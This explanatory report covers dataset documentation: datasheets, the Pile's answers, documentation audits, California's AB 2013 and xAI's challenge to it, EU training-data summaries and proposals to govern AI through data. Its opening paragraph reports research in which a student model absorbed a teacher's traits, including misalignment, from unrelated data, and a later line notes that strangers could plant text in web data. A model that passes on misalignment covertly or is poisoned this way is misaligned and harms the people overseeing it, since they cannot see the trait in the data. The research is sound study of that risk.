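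In other cases, even reading the items together does not reveal what a model will learn from them. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Askin and colleagues describe experiments in which a student picked up its teacher's traits from unrelated data. One student came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers produced by a teacher that preferred them. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. Askin's team found that it passed even when the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher only scored its words. In their experiments the student and teacher began as copies of the same model, so the risk may be smaller between unrelated models. To rule it out, a developer has to know which model produced or scored the data, and the text does not show this.

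## Datasheets for datasets: the proposal and its use in practice

Developers can learn which model produced a list of numbers, or whether the people in a photograph agreed to its use, only if somebody recorded that information. The best-known proposal for recording such information is the datasheet, a document in which a dataset's makers answer a standard set of questions about it. Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind the Gender Shades audit, and six colleagues circulated a first draft of the proposal in March 2018. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published the final version in December 2021.

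Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics. A company that makes capacitors, small parts that store electric charge, publishes a sheet with each product's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Real capacitors differ from the theoretical ideal in ways that matter in some circuits but not others, so an engineer reads the sheet before choosing one. Similarly, a collection of web pages from 2014 may suit a study of grammar but not a chatbot that answers questions about the news.

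The comparison with electronic components is weaker for testing. International committees set standard tests for components, whereas dataset makers mostly describe what they did. Gebru and colleagues therefore don't offer a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

Their questions fall into seven groups:

- Motivation: why did the makers create the dataset, for whom, and who paid?
- Composition: what does each item consist of, and can a user identify people from it?
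- Collection: how did the makers get the data, what did they pay the people who gathered it, and did the people in it consent?
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what did the makers change, and did they keep the original?
- Uses: what have people done with the dataset, and what should they not do with it?
- Distribution: who may have it, and under what licence?
- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and how will users hear about it?

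Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, while a difficult question can still change their plans. The creators answer the questions on composition and collection once they have the data, those on cleaning and labelling after that work, and those on distribution and maintenance before they share the dataset. Gebru and colleagues don't want software to write the answers, because answering the questions is meant to make the creators think about what they are doing.

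The researchers tried out drafts of the datasheet questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread those questions among the other sections. After advice from lawyers, the researchers also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

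### Six questions about the Pile

The Pile is a collection of 211 million documents, mostly in English, that EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources for training language models. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answered an early version of the datasheet questions in *Datasheet for the Pile*. The table summarises six of their answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the makers create it? | To train large language models, which need huge amounts of text |
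| How did they get the books in it? | They took over Books3, a set of 196,640 books that others had collected in ways "not all of which have been publicly disclosed" |
| Is any of the data under copyright? | Almost all of Books3 is, along with much of the academic writing, but the makers believe US law allows this use |
| Did anyone notify the people in the data? | No |
| Can a user identify individuals? | "Not applicable" |
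| Will the makers update it? | No, and any second version would be a separate dataset |

The answer about copyright is the most likely to change a user's decision. EleutherAI released the Pile under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, so a company that checked only the licence would see no obstacle. The company would learn from the datasheet that about an eighth of the text comes from Books3, and that its right to use those books depends on fair use, an American legal doctrine that may not protect it in other countries. It could then use EleutherAI's code to build a version without the books. Such a frank answer is risky for whoever writes it, since a datasheet can expose a dataset's makers to legal trouble, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge.

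The answer "not applicable" to the question about identifying individuals is wrong. The Pile includes 517,401 emails between employees of the energy company Enron, and the makers say elsewhere in the datasheet that they kept speakers' names in the records of the European Parliament. This answer could mislead a developer who wanted to avoid personal data, although the makers say under another question that they expect the Pile to contain sensitive information.

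EleutherAI's datasheet for the Pile used the early version of the form, which had a separate section on law and ethics that Gebru's team later dropped. EleutherAI answered four of the questions in that section in one or two words. It released the Pile on 1 January 2021 but did not finish the datasheet until January 2022. By then, developers had trained at least five families of large language models on the Pile. They could consult a research paper about it, but not the datasheet.

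### Formats for other readers

The Pile's datasheet is long, and few people will read one that long for every dataset they consider. Other researchers have proposed formats for particular fields or for readers in a hurry. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) lists six such formats, as well as specialised versions for art and health data. The table compares the datasheet with four of the alternatives.

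| Format | What it records | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers about the dataset's whole life | Anyone deciding whether to use the dataset |
| Data statement | Whose language the data contains and who labelled it | Researchers and developers who work with language |
| Dataset nutrition label | A short overview with statistics and charts | Developers comparing datasets before they train a model |
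| Data card | A summary that gives the reasons for important choices | Mixed teams, including people who don't write code |
| Croissant | Fields with fixed names, in a file that software can read | Search tools and programs that load data |

A data statement is useful when the meaning of a text depends on who is speaking. An annotator who doesn't speak African American English may mark a friendly remark in that dialect as abuse. If the data statement describes the annotators and the speakers, a developer can see the mismatch before training a moderation tool on the labels.

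MLCommons publishes Croissant, a metadata format with ten basic fields, such as name and licence, and twenty on responsible AI, such as how people collected and annotated the data. A program could use Croissant files to list all of a site's datasets whose licences allow commercial use, but it could not check whether those licences were correct. Making the same list from written datasheets would take a person weeks.

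### What dataset pages include

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in conference proceedings in 2023, covers 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The researchers turned the datasheet questions into a checklist and looked for each item on the page where users download the data. Very few pages had more than half of the items.

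| Information | Share of pages that included it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people had already used the dataset for | 95% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| How the makers acquired the data | 53% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Whether people consented (38 datasets about people) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |

Site design explains much of this. Every page on OpenML and UCI gave a licence, as did 48 per cent of pages on Hugging Face. OpenML and UCI have a field for the licence, so a site could get more answers about consent by adding a field for that too, though some makers would probably enter "not applicable". The researchers checked only whether an answer existed, and they did not look at papers about the datasets, which often contain more information. The documentation could therefore be better or worse than these figures suggest.

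Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. The site suggests a five-section template called a dataset card. 30.9 per cent of the datasets had a card with any content, but those datasets accounted for 95.0 per cent of downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86.0 per cent of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads.

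Good documentation may attract users, or well-known datasets may come from larger teams with more time to write. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1 per cent of the text.

A completed field can also be wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative published an audit of the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, it found licence omission rates above 70 per cent and error rates above 50 per cent. A small company that relies on a wrongly listed licence could build a product on data whose makers allowed only research. The much better figure of 79 per cent in the table above covers only a small set of popular datasets and counts wrong licences as well as right ones.

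Croissant has spread quickly. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all support it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required a Croissant file with the responsible-AI fields for every dataset submitted in 2026. In a survey about the datasets track after the 2025 conference, 16 per cent of responding authors reported difficulties with submission, mostly with hosting their data or creating the Croissant file.

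Support from a hosting site is limited evidence of good documentation, because the site's software can work out a dataset's structure from its files but can't find out whether anyone consented. The NeurIPS rule matters more, because researchers who want to publish there have to comply. It doesn't apply to companies that publish nothing about their data. Those companies are bound only by laws such as those in California and the European Union that require summaries of training data.

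Interviews help explain why so many fields stay empty. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports on interviews in which 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered questions from the datasheet. The researchers concluded that current documentation was "largely ad hoc and myopic". The practitioners wanted a format they could adapt to their projects and fit into their existing workflows. Gebru and colleagues had expected this need and encouraged teams to change the questions.

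A careful datasheet can be useful in ordinary engineering. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, read ten datasheets and ten model cards, which are similar documents about models. They found much information that engineers could turn into formal requirements, although some of it was repetitive and the level of detail varied. They had looked for high-quality examples, so an average datasheet would probably offer less.

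### Whether a datasheet changes what engineers do

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested whether engineers who have a datasheet are more likely to notice ethical problems. In the experiment, which a journal published in 2021, Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students the same task. In the task, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software that would detect faces, and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The participants received 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that about 71 per cent appeared to show men and 89 per cent white people.

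Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet. In it, Boyd acknowledged that the data came from a source whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented. All participants then spent about 25 minutes planning an approach while thinking aloud.

Ten of the eleven people given a datasheet opened it. Seven of the eleven raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the twelve who had no datasheet. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the datasheet had no effect, a random split of the same people would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15 per cent of the time.

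The recordings give a better idea of how a datasheet can help. Four of the seven were reading it when they first raised a problem. One engineer, who read the whole datasheet in order, at first joked about not caring about restrictions or confidentiality, but then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's effects on the people in it. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". The Pile's makers gave the same answer to the same question, so even their one-word replies may do some good. All four participants who considered replacing the dataset had the datasheet.

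Boyd then interviewed the participants, asking increasingly direct questions. By the end, all but one had named an ethical problem, and the exception had never opened the datasheet. Eleven of them had raised none while they worked, so they apparently knew about such problems but had not thought to mention them. A manager might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, with far less work, by asking people about ethical problems.

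Boyd ran the experiment in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing. The problems were also fairly obvious, and the datasheet described some of them. A reader could more easily miss a problem like the hospital algorithm's target label, because "total cost in the following year" looks harmless in a list of fields. No one built a system, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have set their concerns aside to meet a deadline.

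Newer trials on this question are hard to find. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes an experiment with 16 participants, some of whom used a tool that nudged them to document a model as they built it. The experiment tested how to get people to write documentation, not how to get readers to act on it.

Research papers offer some evidence on what happens when people use a dataset carelessly. Researchers often use German Credit, a set of loan records, to test whether algorithms treat men and women equally. According to a 2019 correction to its documentation, one of its codes covers both single men and women who are not single, so nobody can reliably work out an applicant's sex. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that 10 of 22 publications that used the dataset reported extracting sex or gender from it. Some of these researchers may have done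 their work before the correction. The researchers' descriptions of their methods made the mistake easy to find but did not prevent it.

### Documents written after the fact

Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to start on the datasheet questions before collecting any data, but in practice creators write most documentation afterwards. By then they know how the dataset turned out, and can present a lucky find or a shortcut as something they planned.

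Will Orr and Kate Crawford, a co-author of the datasheet proposal, published interviews with dataset makers in 2024 that support this worry. The makers described a messy process in which they took shortcuts, ran short of resources and were unsure who was accountable for the result. Milagros Miceli and colleagues raised a related objection in 2021, after fieldwork at two data-processing companies and 30 interviews with data workers and computer vision practitioners. They want documentation to expose the working conditions and power relations that shape data. ImageNet's makers, for example, could have truthfully reported that several workers approved each picture of a "loser" without telling readers that the workers had no way to reject the category.

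Of the 100 dataset pages, only 8 had any information about who collected the data or what they earned, and only 11 had any about who cleaned or labelled it. Gebru's questions already cover data collectors and their pay, so better questions alone won't fill this gap. Sony published a separate document about the crowd workers behind FHIBE, which shows that a well-funded team can fill it.

The Pile's datasheet supports only part of the criticism. Its makers had clearly lost track of some details after a year. Two answers still contain the placeholder "[date]", and the makers give 1 September 2020 as the end of data collection but describe Hacker News posts from as late as 20 September. But they were open about weaknesses in their work, admitting that they chose their sample of Common Crawl arbitrarily and have no idea how representative any of the 22 parts is.

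Late documentation is also the only kind available for a dataset that already exists. Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild about ten years after its release, which was possible largely because its makers had kept good records. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) also describes documentation written after release as useful, but warns that gaps in the original documentation may already have spread to derived datasets, as with DukeMTMC.

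Hutchinson and colleagues propose that teams write documentation throughout the work, so that they don't have to justify decisions afterwards. A team would produce a list of requirements, a design, a diary of the work, a test report and a maintenance plan. The diary addresses Orr and Crawford's findings most directly, because the people doing the work would record each surprise and compromise when it happened. But all this takes effort, and many teams don't complete even one dataset card, so few are likely to keep up five documents unless an employer or a regulator requires them to.

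### Letting software fill in the answers

Hugging Face now hosts more than 500,000 public datasets, and people created over 32,000 a month in 2025. Nobody will document all of these by hand. Arda and colleagues tested whether language models can document a dataset by reading the paper that introduced it and filling in Croissant's 30 fields.

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in the fields for 102 papers. Twenty-two volunteers then compared its answers with the papers and judged them fully correct in 83.4 per cent of 9,595 ratings. The volunteers saw the model's answers first, which may have made them more lenient than if they had started from a blank form. The researchers also compared 24 systems and found that a model that read the whole paper and answered everything at once did better than systems that divided the job into steps. All the systems had the most trouble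 with long answers that draw on several parts of a paper, such as an account of how people collected the data.

Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they can't extract information that isn't in the papers. In the 102 papers, 35.6 per cent of the responsible-AI fields had no answer in the text. A model should leave these fields blank, because a user may mistake a guess for a fact and never ask the dataset's makers.

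Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the literature and concluded that automated documentation often contains errors and biases but is better than none. That is reasonable for the thousands of datasets that have no documentation. Appel also points out that the existing standards leave out security and proposes adding a section on it. Gebru's questions don't cover, for example, whether a stranger could have planted text in the data, which matters for any dataset from the open web.

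Gebru objects to automating datasheets because it spares the makers the thinking. This objection applies much more to some fields of a datasheet than to others. Software may as well fill in the file size, since nobody learns much from typing it in, but a team that has to explain why it did not ask for consent might decide to ask. Software could show makers such questions before they collect any data, and Boyd's interviews suggest that most of them would have an answer.

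## Laws that require disclosure of training data: California and the European Union

Datasheets are voluntary, and companies that treat their training data as a secret rarely write them. California and the European Union therefore require developers to publish a shorter summary of the data behind their models. The summaries so far are too vague for most photographers and writers to tell whether a company used their work. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nevertheless argues that California's law forces it to give away trade secrets.

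### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), it covers any person, company, or state or local agency that builds a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does. A small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to Californians may therefore need to publish a summary of its training data, even if the service is free. The law applies to systems released since 1 January 2022.

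Developers must post on their websites a "high-level summary" that covers twelve categories of information. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, as well as defence and national security systems available only to the federal government.

California's statute contains no penalty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce the statute through its Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. None of the required disclosure categories covers dangerous material, so a developer need not disclose whether its data includes child abuse images or text about biological weapons. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston criticises this omission because the law does require developers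 to disclose less important facts, such as when they first used each dataset.

### Two summaries compared with the statute

The table compares the twelve categories with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* and Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). Aggregate consumer information means data about groups of consumers that no longer identifies individuals.

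| Required information | OpenAI | Inflection AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers | Public, licensed and proprietary datasets |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Helps systems understand language and the world | Helps build models with emotional and "raw" intelligence |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | 4 to 5 petabytes |
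| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual material | Mostly text, some voice recordings, with labels such as "friendly" or "repetitive" |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright | Some data may be protected |
| Bought or licensed | Some comes through partnerships | Some is licensed |
| Personal information | Some data may include it | May be there incidentally |
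| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it | None known, but may be there incidentally |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" | Removing duplicates, filtering for quality and content, mixing datasets, standardising formats |
| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | From 2022, continuing |
| First use | 2021 | 2022 |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, for example to fill gaps |

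Both companies touch on every category, but neither names any datasets or their owners. The law requires them to state whether the data includes personal information, and both say only that it may.

Even the numbers are hard to use. Inflection AI gives a storage size and a range of examples per dataset, but not how many datasets it has. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so 4 petabytes would hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, four times the pool that Li and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl. The figure probably includes duplicates, raw web pages or recordings, and it doesn't show how much text the models learned from. OpenAI's date of first use can't apply to all its models, since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. It may refer only to systems the law covers, but OpenAI doesn't explain the date.

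An illustrator who reads either summary learns that the company used public material, some of which may be under copyright, but not whether it used a particular drawing. OpenAI also says its users can stop it from training on their content, but this doesn't help an illustrator whose work somebody else posted on another site.

A fairness auditor would want to know whose language and pictures the data contains and what the filters removed. Neither company breaks its data down by language, dialect or region. OpenAI's "variety of techniques" or Inflection AI's content filtering could include a word list as crude as C4's. Inflection AI's labels are the most useful detail, because an auditor could at least ask who applied words like "friendly" and which dialects those people knew.

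Johnston checked Anthropic's disclosure against the statute and found similar gaps. Anthropic put its data at billions of tokens, although Meta had trained a model on 15 trillion in 2024. It referred readers to its models' system cards for the collection period, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 did not give one. Anthropic also left out the pirated books revealed in a lawsuit. Johnston suspects that Claude wrote the disclosure, but thinks it may be the best from any of the big companies.

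Many developers had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish and will probably base their own summaries on it, according to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* notes that the duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Maynard, who has tracked which companies publish summaries.

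The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) introduced an official form that companies must use, as a "common minimal baseline". The form requires more specific answers than California's law. Companies tick a range for the amount of text, images, audio and video. They list large public datasets and the names of their crawlers, and summarise the most relevant web domains crawled. They also describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

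OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl as a source of text and GPTBot as the company's crawler, which OpenAI says is designed to obey robots.txt. A writer can search Common Crawl's public index for their own pages and check their website's logs for visits from GPTBot. Neither check would prove that the model learned from the writer's work, because OpenAI filtered the data afterwards, but both are leads that the company's California summary doesn't give.

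Other answers are less helpful. In the form's field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as patent repositories. It ticks "other", rather than "yes" or "no", on whether it has commercial licensing agreements with rights holders. It says its crawled data starts in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so some of it presumably came from someone else's archive.

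xAI published a European summary on 8 July 2026, while it was fighting the Californian one. In the space for large public datasets, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names none and refers to publicly available sources on the internet. On languages, xAI and OpenAI use the same sentence, which promises "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". An auditor can't learn from it how much Maltese either model read.

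The differences between the two forms are more useful. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which includes commitments to respect copyright opt-outs, and xAI has not. xAI describes an opt-out only for users of X, its social network, so an illustrator with a personal website has less reason to expect xAI's crawler to obey robots.txt. OpenAI also mentions comparing files with fingerprints of known illegal material, a check that would have caught many of the abuse images in LAION-5B. xAI lists keyword rules and classifiers but no fingerprints. It may have left them out of a short answer, but a child protection organisation can now ask whether it uses them.

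AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, found 80 European summaries and scored each for transparency and usefulness. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that many were hard to find, vague or incomplete. It also cites a news report that the EU's AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied, and they can be fined if they haven't.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a brief summary of its own the next day. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. Forced disclosure would therefore take its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. It also argued that the law unconstitutionally compels speech and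 is too vague. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the company said it could not tell whether "the Internet" was a sufficient answer or whether it had to name sources such as the Library of Congress.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his reasoning. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had written about the industry in general and had not identified anything distinctive about its own data or cleaning methods. He was also unconvinced that the law was vague, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

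LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that a company with a new filtering method could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. xAI has already published its broad sources, approximate quantities and crawling dates in its European summary, which supports this point. xAI's worry would be more reasonable if California required companies to name their datasets, because a competitor could then collect the same ones.

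The free-speech claim depended on how strictly the court should examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. For commercial speech, courts require only that a law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Bernal thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, because the evidence did not yet show whether the law required more disclosure than necessary.

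The published summaries weaken California's argument that the law helps consumers, because a customer could hardly use the table above to choose between OpenAI and Inflection AI. More detailed summaries would help consumers more, but would also strengthen the claim that the law exposes trade secrets.

xAI appealed. In May it told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that "consumer curiosity" was not a good enough reason to compel speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California answered in July that the law covers "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) prints the passage). A group of AI researchers supported the state. In MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency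 Law* (2026), they warn that secret training data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination, which means that a model has already seen the questions on which people test it.

The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to temporarily suspend the law, and developers must comply in the meantime. The court's reasoning could still affect other laws. LawAI warns that xAI's free-speech argument, if it succeeded, would also call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information.

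### Secrecy and burden

Developers have a plausible commercial reason for secrecy. Li and colleagues got a much better model just by giving their filter different examples of good writing, and a competitor could copy such a choice from a one-sentence description. But a list of sources doesn't reveal how a company filters and mixes them, so this is a stronger reason to keep the methods secret than to keep the sources secret.

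Companies also fear lawsuits. Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright cases have given developers a reason to reveal less. A company that names a pirated collection gives evidence to the people whose books are in it. This explains why companies withhold the information but is a poor reason to let them, because those people need it most. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright counsel told California lawmakers that the state should not require developers to tell rights holders whether their works are in the training data. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that the lawyer pointed instead to the company's agreements with publishers such as the Associated Press.

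The burden of compliance depends on how much detail a law requires. Another California bill, AB 412, would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they trained on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls this practically impossible in an article that Techdirt republished as *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026). The US Copyright Office has no list of works that software can search, and a picture on a forum may not show who owns it. Large companies could hire lawyers to deal with this, but a volunteer who adapts an open model might give up.

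That objection is strong against AB 412 but weak against AB 2013, which lets developers give rough quantities and only requires them to disclose whether any of the data is protected. AB 2013 poses a harder problem for companies that build on someone else's model, since they may know little about its data. Bernal left open whether the law covers systems a developer licenses from a third party.

### Lists of contents and the reasons behind them

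Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI companies on how much they disclose. Orr reports that in December 2025 the index found training data was still among the subjects companies disclosed least about, particularly how they acquire the data and its characteristics.

Orr, whose interviews with dataset makers revealed shortcuts and unclear responsibility, doubts that longer lists would make companies accountable. A list of contents doesn't show why a company included something, or how anyone could object. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers decide which page to fetch next. Research on other crawlers suggests that the rules for choosing pages can favour older, well-linked English pages from established institutions. A complete list of pages would show that imbalance but not which rule to change.

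The hospital algorithm supports this argument, because its mistake was in the reason for using cost, which a list of its data would not have revealed. But outsiders found the résumés in CommonPool and the abuse images in LAION-5B from the contents alone. Dodge and colleagues used both kinds of information, because they had C4's filtering rules and could recreate the pages those rules removed. Requiring reasons would therefore be a useful addition to a detailed account of contents, but a poor substitute for one, because a company can always think of a respectable reason afterwards.

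### Duties about the quality of data

A company can comply with a disclosure law even if its data is poor, as long as it describes the data accurately. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets standards for the quality of the data used in systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the places where the system will operate and the people there, and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also check the data for biases and gaps and state their assumptions about what it measures.

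If a tool like the hospital algorithm had counted as high-risk, the duty to set out assumptions would have required its developer to write down that the tool treated cost as a measure of need. A buyer or regulator could then have objected before any patient missed out on a place.

These duties do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, Article 10 does not require makers of hiring software to check their data for bias, although Europeans can read summaries of the data used to train chatbots.

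### Governing advanced AI through data

Rules for the most advanced AI usually identify models by their size or by the amount of computation used to train them. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that these are poor guides to danger. One problem is that governments disagree on the threshold. The EU set it at 10²⁵ calculations, while a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set it at 10²⁶. By one estimate, training GPT-4 took 2.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the EU threshold but below the US one.

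A small model trained on the right data can also beat a much larger one at a particular task. On a test of outlining objects in photographs, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while a general-purpose Google model with 3 billion scored 73.4. Such software can assess damage to buildings or help select military targets. Models also need less computation as methods improve. In under a year, the best accuracy of one family of image classifiers rose from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent, while the calculations needed to classify a single picture fell by 42 per cent. The legal thresholds count the calculations used in training, so this result supports the argument only indirectly.

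Gupta and colleagues would rather regulate training data. Laws already restrict child abuse material, personal information and classified documents, and governments could apply them to training sets before a company spends anything on training. They also propose measuring, for each risky task, whether a model's size or its data limits its performance, so that developers would know whether to shrink the model or remove part of the dataset. Rules about data would be least effective when a model derives something dangerous from harmless pieces of information, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge can happen. The small model in Li and Tang's experiment did this with side effects of drugs.

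Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, are mainly concerned with catastrophes, such as a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon. They point out that governments can track computer chips but cannot reliably monitor what a data centre does with them. Testing happens after training and can miss abilities. They propose five measures:

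- Canary tokens: people who publish dangerous material would put a unique string of characters in it, and developers would have to discard any document containing one.
- Filtering: developers would have to remove harmful content from training data, using criteria from government safety agencies.
- Reporting: developers of large models and companies that sell data would disclose their datasets to a government auditor.
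- Security: developers would have to protect their datasets, and the software that generates synthetic data, against theft.
- Customer checks: sellers of certain datasets would have to verify buyers' identities and report them to the government.

A canary token fails if someone copies a document, such as a laboratory protocol, without it. A regulator would also have to give developers the list of canary tokens, and anyone who obtained that list could use it to search for the dangerous documents. LAION faced the same problem when it removed links to abuse images.

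Confidential reporting would address much of xAI's complaint, because competitors would not see the data. It might also face a different constitutional test, since Bernal distinguished between making a company inform the public and making it report to the government. But the illustrator and the fairness auditor would learn nothing from it. Hausenloy and colleagues would also spare small companies by limiting reporting to developers above a threshold, so a small model trained on dangerous data would escape reporting, which is the problem Gupta's team describes. Customer checks would cover that case better, because they depend on the dataset's contents rather than the size of the buyer's model.

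Data is easy to copy and hide, which complicates all five measures. Hausenloy and colleagues expect synthetic data to make this worse, because a developer that generates its own data needs no supplier whom a regulator could inspect. Developers already routinely generate their own data. In its European summary, OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that wrote training data for GPT-6 Astra. Because a model can pass traits to another model trained on its output, an auditor would have to examine those models as well as the data they produced.

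## The data cascades interviews: why practitioners slight data work

A law can require representative training data with few errors, but people still have to collect, check and update that data. Most people who build AI systems know this work matters, and many spend much of their time on it, but it earns them less credit than work on models. The best-known evidence comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), for which Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners whose systems could hurt people if the data was bad.

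The participants worked in India (23), the United States (16) and four African countries (14, ten of them in Nigeria). Most were engineers or startup founders. Nineteen worked on health, such as cancer diagnosis, and ten on farming and food. Others worked on loans, landslides, road safety or wildlife.

The researchers defined a data cascade as a chain of harms that starts with a problem in the data and grows as people build on that data. Of the participants, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in a single project.

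These figures come from what people described in video calls of about 75 minutes between May and July 2020. The pandemic prevented the researchers from watching anyone at work. They found participants through professional networks and personal contacts, and most of their questions were about data quality and its effects. The interviews are therefore good evidence that experienced practitioners recognise this kind of failure, but 92 per cent is not an estimate of the share of AI projects it affects. The interviews also can't show whether bad data causes more failures than other problems, such as badly written software.

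### Four triggers

Sambasivan and colleagues grouped the cascades by what set them off. The table gives the share of participants who reported each trigger.

| Trigger | Everyone | India | East and West Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable physical conditions | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
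| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Physical conditions cause trouble when a team trains a model on clean data and then uses it somewhere messy. For example, wind moves a traffic camera, or a drop of oil blurs a medical image and the model classifies the blur as cancer. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use.

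Engineers who don't know a subject well can also train models on bad examples without noticing. One participant's model learned from insurers' past claims decisions, 10 to 15 per cent of which the participant thought were wrong.

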